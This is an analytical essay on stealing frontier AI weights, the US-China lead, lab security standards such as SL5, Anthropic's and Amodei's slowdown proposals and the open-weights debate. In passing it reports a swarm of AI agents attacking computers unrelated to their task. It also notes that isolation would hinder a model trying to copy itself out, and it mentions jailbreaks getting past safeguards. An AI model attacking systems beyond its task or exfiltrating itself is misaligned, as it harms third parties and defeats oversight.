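By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Chinese and only months behind the American leaders. At METR's doubling time, a three-month lead corresponds roughly to a time horizon 1.8 times as long, a six-month lead to 3.2 times and a nine-month lead to 5.7 times.

If China is six months behind and steals the leader's newest model, it closes the gap only briefly. Its own developers would have reached the same level six months later anyway, so unless the stolen model speeds up their research, the theft gains China at most six months' use of a better model. A company that distills or steals a rival's model could still get ahead by adding discoveries of its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed otherwise about distillation in September 2026, saying that the Chinese copy American models and "can never get ahead of us".

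A theft would be worth more if the thief took an unreleased model, because the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. An average can also understate the effect of a sudden new ability. If the newest model can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography and one from six months earlier can't, those six months matter far more than a factor of 3.2 suggests. A state with no AI industry of its own, such as North Korea, can download a Chinese model for free, so it too would gain most from a theft if the latest models could do something dangerous that the free ones couldn't.

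### Did the key breakthroughs leak?

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner forecast that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He expected the breakthroughs to come from methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, because developers were running short of text to train on. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained this way to reason at length, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning. A Chinese company therefore had a version of the method within about seven months of the forecast.

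Aschenbrenner was right that China would soon have the method, but nobody has shown publicly that it got there through a leak. The Google engineer Linwei Ding took his files before Aschenbrenner made that prediction, and they concerned chips and the software that runs them. DeepSeek may have worked out the method itself, a possibility Patel had raised, and distillation may have helped.

The small gap between the two countries doesn't settle the matter either. Situational Awareness predicted that a few American companies would pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. The companies have not pulled far ahead, but that could be because the secrets leaked or because they were easier to rediscover than Aschenbrenner thought.

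The distillation campaigns do count against the most alarming claim about leaks, which is that China already downloads all American AI research and code every night. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed this was happening. A company with that access, or with the weights, would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts to extract Claude's reasoning. Chinese intelligence might have kept the stolen material from the companies, but then the material would have done little to improve the models they released.

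## What follows for lab security, the race and open release?

Aschenbrenner thought the threat of weights theft clearly meant that AI companies should accept the slowdown that comes with security strong enough to stop state hackers. This is less clear if a stolen model would let China catch up for only a few months. People who share most of his premises also disagree about whether the United States should speed up or slow down AI development, and about whether anyone should publish a leading model's weights.

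### Aschenbrenner's security programme

He wanted AI companies to start with measures they could take alone, by copying secretive businesses. Situational Awareness notes that quantitative trading firms keep their secrets, even though a trader could give away a firm's edge in an hour's conversation. He thought similar habits would protect AI companies against ordinary commercial espionage.

He expected much worse once China understood what the technology could do. Companies would then need data centres for training and running models that had no outside connection and were guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in secure rooms like those where American officials read top-secret papers. Running any code would require sign-off from several people. Staff would need security clearances and would accept constant monitoring, integrity tests and less freedom to leave. The National Security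 Agency (NSA) would regularly test the defences by trying to break in.

Aschenbrenner didn't think private companies could do all this, because only a government can threaten leakers with prison and only its spy agencies know how other states attack. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority, and that getting the chance below 10 per cent would require something close to a government project. That is one person's guess. Aschenbrenner also admits that the government's own record is mixed, and his list of successful state hacks includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

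### Is 90 per cent of the pace better than nothing?

One objection is that these measures would slow research down. Aschenbrenner replied that a 10 per cent slowdown might put one company at a disadvantage to its competitors, but that the country would still gain, because advancing at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping the results would be better than advancing at full speed while China instantly stole everything.

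He was comparing a modest cost with a theft that is both certain and total. The sum looks different if theft is only likely, or costs only part of the lead. A developer working at 90 per cent of its former pace loses about 1.2 months of progress in a year. Counting only the lead, the slowdown is worth it if

cut in the yearly chance of theft × months of lead that a theft would cost > 1.2

| Lead that a theft would cost | Cut in the yearly chance of theft needed to break even |
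| --- | --- |
| 24 months | 5 percentage points |
| 6 months | 20 percentage points |
| 3 months | 40 percentage points |
| 1 month | No cut is large enough |

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead, and his case for security is easy to make if the lead is two years. It is harder to make for a lead of a few months, roughly what the United States had over China in late 2026, because security then has to work quite well to be worthwhile.

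The calculation leaves out some things that favour security. Terrorists and smaller states could do harm with a stolen model without catching up. The calculation also gives every month equal value, whereas Aschenbrenner thought a few months could decide everything once AI systems were building their successors. The 10 per cent was his illustration, not a measurement. Nobody has published a good figure for how much isolation hinders a frontier developer, which is partly why Anthropic built its prototypes.

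He also expected the government to demand a security crackdown eventually, and thought companies would lose less time by tightening security step by step than by doing it all at once in an emergency.

### What the highest level would involve

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a draft specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft is designed for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

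The draft puts model development on an isolated network. Inside that network, the machines that hold the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if everything else fails. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted drives.

The draft concedes that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which requires moving large amounts of data between them. One possible workaround it suggests is carrying drives between sites once a day.

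Some safety research would slow down too. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need direct access to the weights, so they would have to get their code tested and signed before running it. But many of the barriers meant for foreign spies would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of the isolated network, which would make some safety experiments less dangerous.

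Two problems are largely outside a company's control. First, current AI chips don't fully meet the draft's requirements. The memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a separate processor, and commercial chip designers generally don't plan for an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Fixing this takes years of work with chip makers. Second, companies can't vet staff the way a government can. The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper checks at each, but leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough.

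OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both timetables hold, SL5 will become available at about the same time as the model that most needs it, or later.

### Anthropic's recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, shows how much a company will do on its own. The policy sets a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic crosses if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress that is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation, and likely to accelerate further.

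Beyond that threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that theft of its weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backs the thieves. It thinks this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, and published risk reports, but it does not promise to reach that level of security on its own.

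Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company paused to add protections while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Aschenbrenner described the same problem when he called security a tragedy of the commons.

In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold at which it recommends SL4 for the whole industry. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models. Less than a month later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's security was at or just below SL3. If that is right, Anthropic is about a level short of its own recommendation, though it had not promised to meet it.

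Even SL4 may be too low, because RAND did not design it to stop a state's top-priority operations. Stealing a model that can build its own successor would probably be a top priority for a rival state. Thiergart and colleagues name protecting a company that is close to fully automating AI research as a primary use for SL5.

In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized Anthropic for lowering the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, which tricks a model past its safeguards, than by stealing the weights.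 That is a fair answer for biological weapons but not for espionage, because a state needs only one copy of the weights, which a single insider could steal.

A legal requirement would remove the disadvantage of acting alone, at least among American companies. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, has called for such requirements. They would not bind Chinese developers, so the national disadvantage shown in the table above would remain.

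### Keep the lead, or slow down first?

Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States should lock down its laboratories and stay ahead, partly to buy time for safety work.

His premises can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose China copies every new American model a month after its developer finishes it. The American lead in models is then one month, whether the companies produce one new model a year or four. Going faster only gives both countries dangerous models sooner, with less time to make them safe. On this view, the United States should slow down or negotiate until the weights are secure.

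Copying a model wouldn't make China equal, because American companies would still have more chips and would still gain something from moving fast. Chinese developers would also keep working if the Americans slowed down, and with a gap of only months, they could catch up without stealing anything.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. His reasons are that AI is speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. He does not give espionage as a reason. He asks companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

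In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and government power over the pace of development. A developer might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he would keep the export controls on chips.

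Theft matters a great deal to a plan like this because a thief doesn't have to wait. If a state stole the stronger model on the first day of a 90-day delay, it could use the model for research for three months while the owner waited. Slowing down therefore makes good security more important. Export controls would help by limiting how many copies the thief could run.

Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness. The company promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that its models are safe, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If it learned that a competitor had stolen its best model, the promise could lapse just when the race became most dangerous.

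Elliot Leavy objects to the whole approach in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Bauschard also criticizes it in *The Race to What?* (2026), but he questions how much a lead in models is worth. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. If a lead in models matters less than Amodei and Aschenbrenner think, then a theft that ends the lead matters less too.

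### Could leaks make the world safer?

Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union and later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Someone might steal or leak an AI model for the same reason.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let another reach superintelligence alone. A rival would first sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and it depends on each side knowing roughly what the other is doing. A project that no foreign spy could see into might look like a bid for dominance and so provoke an attack, though the paper does not defend leaking weights.

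But a rival can learn how far a project has got without having its weights. The authors themselves want states to keep weights away from terrorists. A stolen copy also deters nobody while the theft stays secret.

An agreement could offer the same reassurance more safely. Anthropic suggests that countries or companies under a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights, so security would have to stop only outsiders. But the regime would have to bind intelligence services as well as AI companies, and a government would need very good evidence before relaxing its security. So far the United States and China have got as far as a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

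### If rivals will steal it anyway, why not publish?

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to every state at once, rather than only to the one that steals them. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore counts strongly against publishing the most capable models.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, used the risk of theft to argue for open release in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that models fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies make theft fairly easy. If American companies kept all their models closed, he argued, a few big companies and America's adversaries would likely have the best ones, while startups, universities and small businesses went without. Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner agree that states can steal the weights, but Aschenbrenner wants to make theft harder, while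 Zuckerberg thinks that closing models won't keep them from adversaries.

Zuckerberg's reply is strongest when the thief is China. If Chinese spies will get the model whatever its owner does, publishing it gives China little that it wouldn't have had. But publishing also lets many others download the model, including terrorist groups and criminal gangs that could never break into a leading AI company.

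He also treats theft as if it were certain and immediate. A state might fail to steal a model, or succeed only after the developer has built a better one. Publishing the model guarantees that the state can get it, and the developer can't take it back. If China has an even chance of stealing a model before it becomes outdated, publishing it doubles China's chance of having it by then and removes the delay.

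Keeping models closed does hold back startups and universities, but less than he suggests, because they can still pay to use these models. However, they can't freely inspect or change them, they have to trust the owner with their data, and they can lose access.

Many of them did lose access in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models down. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept access.

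The harm from publishing a model's weights depends on what else is available. A rival state gains almost nothing from a model no better than the Chinese models anyone can already download. But releasing the first model that can find flaws in widely used cryptography would give every state and criminal that ability. A company that waits until others have equally good models, or until defenders have fixed the flaws its model can exploit, keeps many of the benefits of openness with less risk.

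### The 2026 debate over open weights

By August 2026, Zuckerberg was relying more on other arguments. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he now considered control by a single entity the biggest risk from AI. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (2026) reports that he also wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

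Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, shares Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power. In a blog post quoted in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu says that everyone should have the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply, and that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

American companies had made their own case on 24 July in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August and quotes the letter's point about theft, that closed models are not inherently safe because "they can be breached, misused, or fail". This claim is weaker than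 Zuckerberg's and easier to defend, because a company can accept that someone might steal its model without concluding that it may as well publish it.

Anthropic did not sign, and some critics accused it of wanting a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied that the company had ever sought one and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not it published them. He favoured export controls on chips, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests. These policies would allow open release, but not necessarily of the most capable models.

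### What the US government controls

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would not stop anyone from stealing an American model, and China could keep using its own models.

The government's clearest action on models was to block foreign access to Anthropic's newest ones, which are closed. Officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again after reviewing "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July. The official in charge of export controls later told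 Congress that the order rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reports.

Its legal basis was shaky. A Harvard Law Review blog essay notes that the order covered the models but did not say which controlled technology a foreign user might get from them. The Biden administration had planned an export category for the weights of advanced closed models, with published weights exempt, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

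American export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has published. For a few weeks in 2026, Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a foreign customer use a model on its own secure servers, while other American companies could publish weights for anyone to download. A licence requirement also couldn't protect Anthropic's weights from theft, because it binds only the company that holds them.
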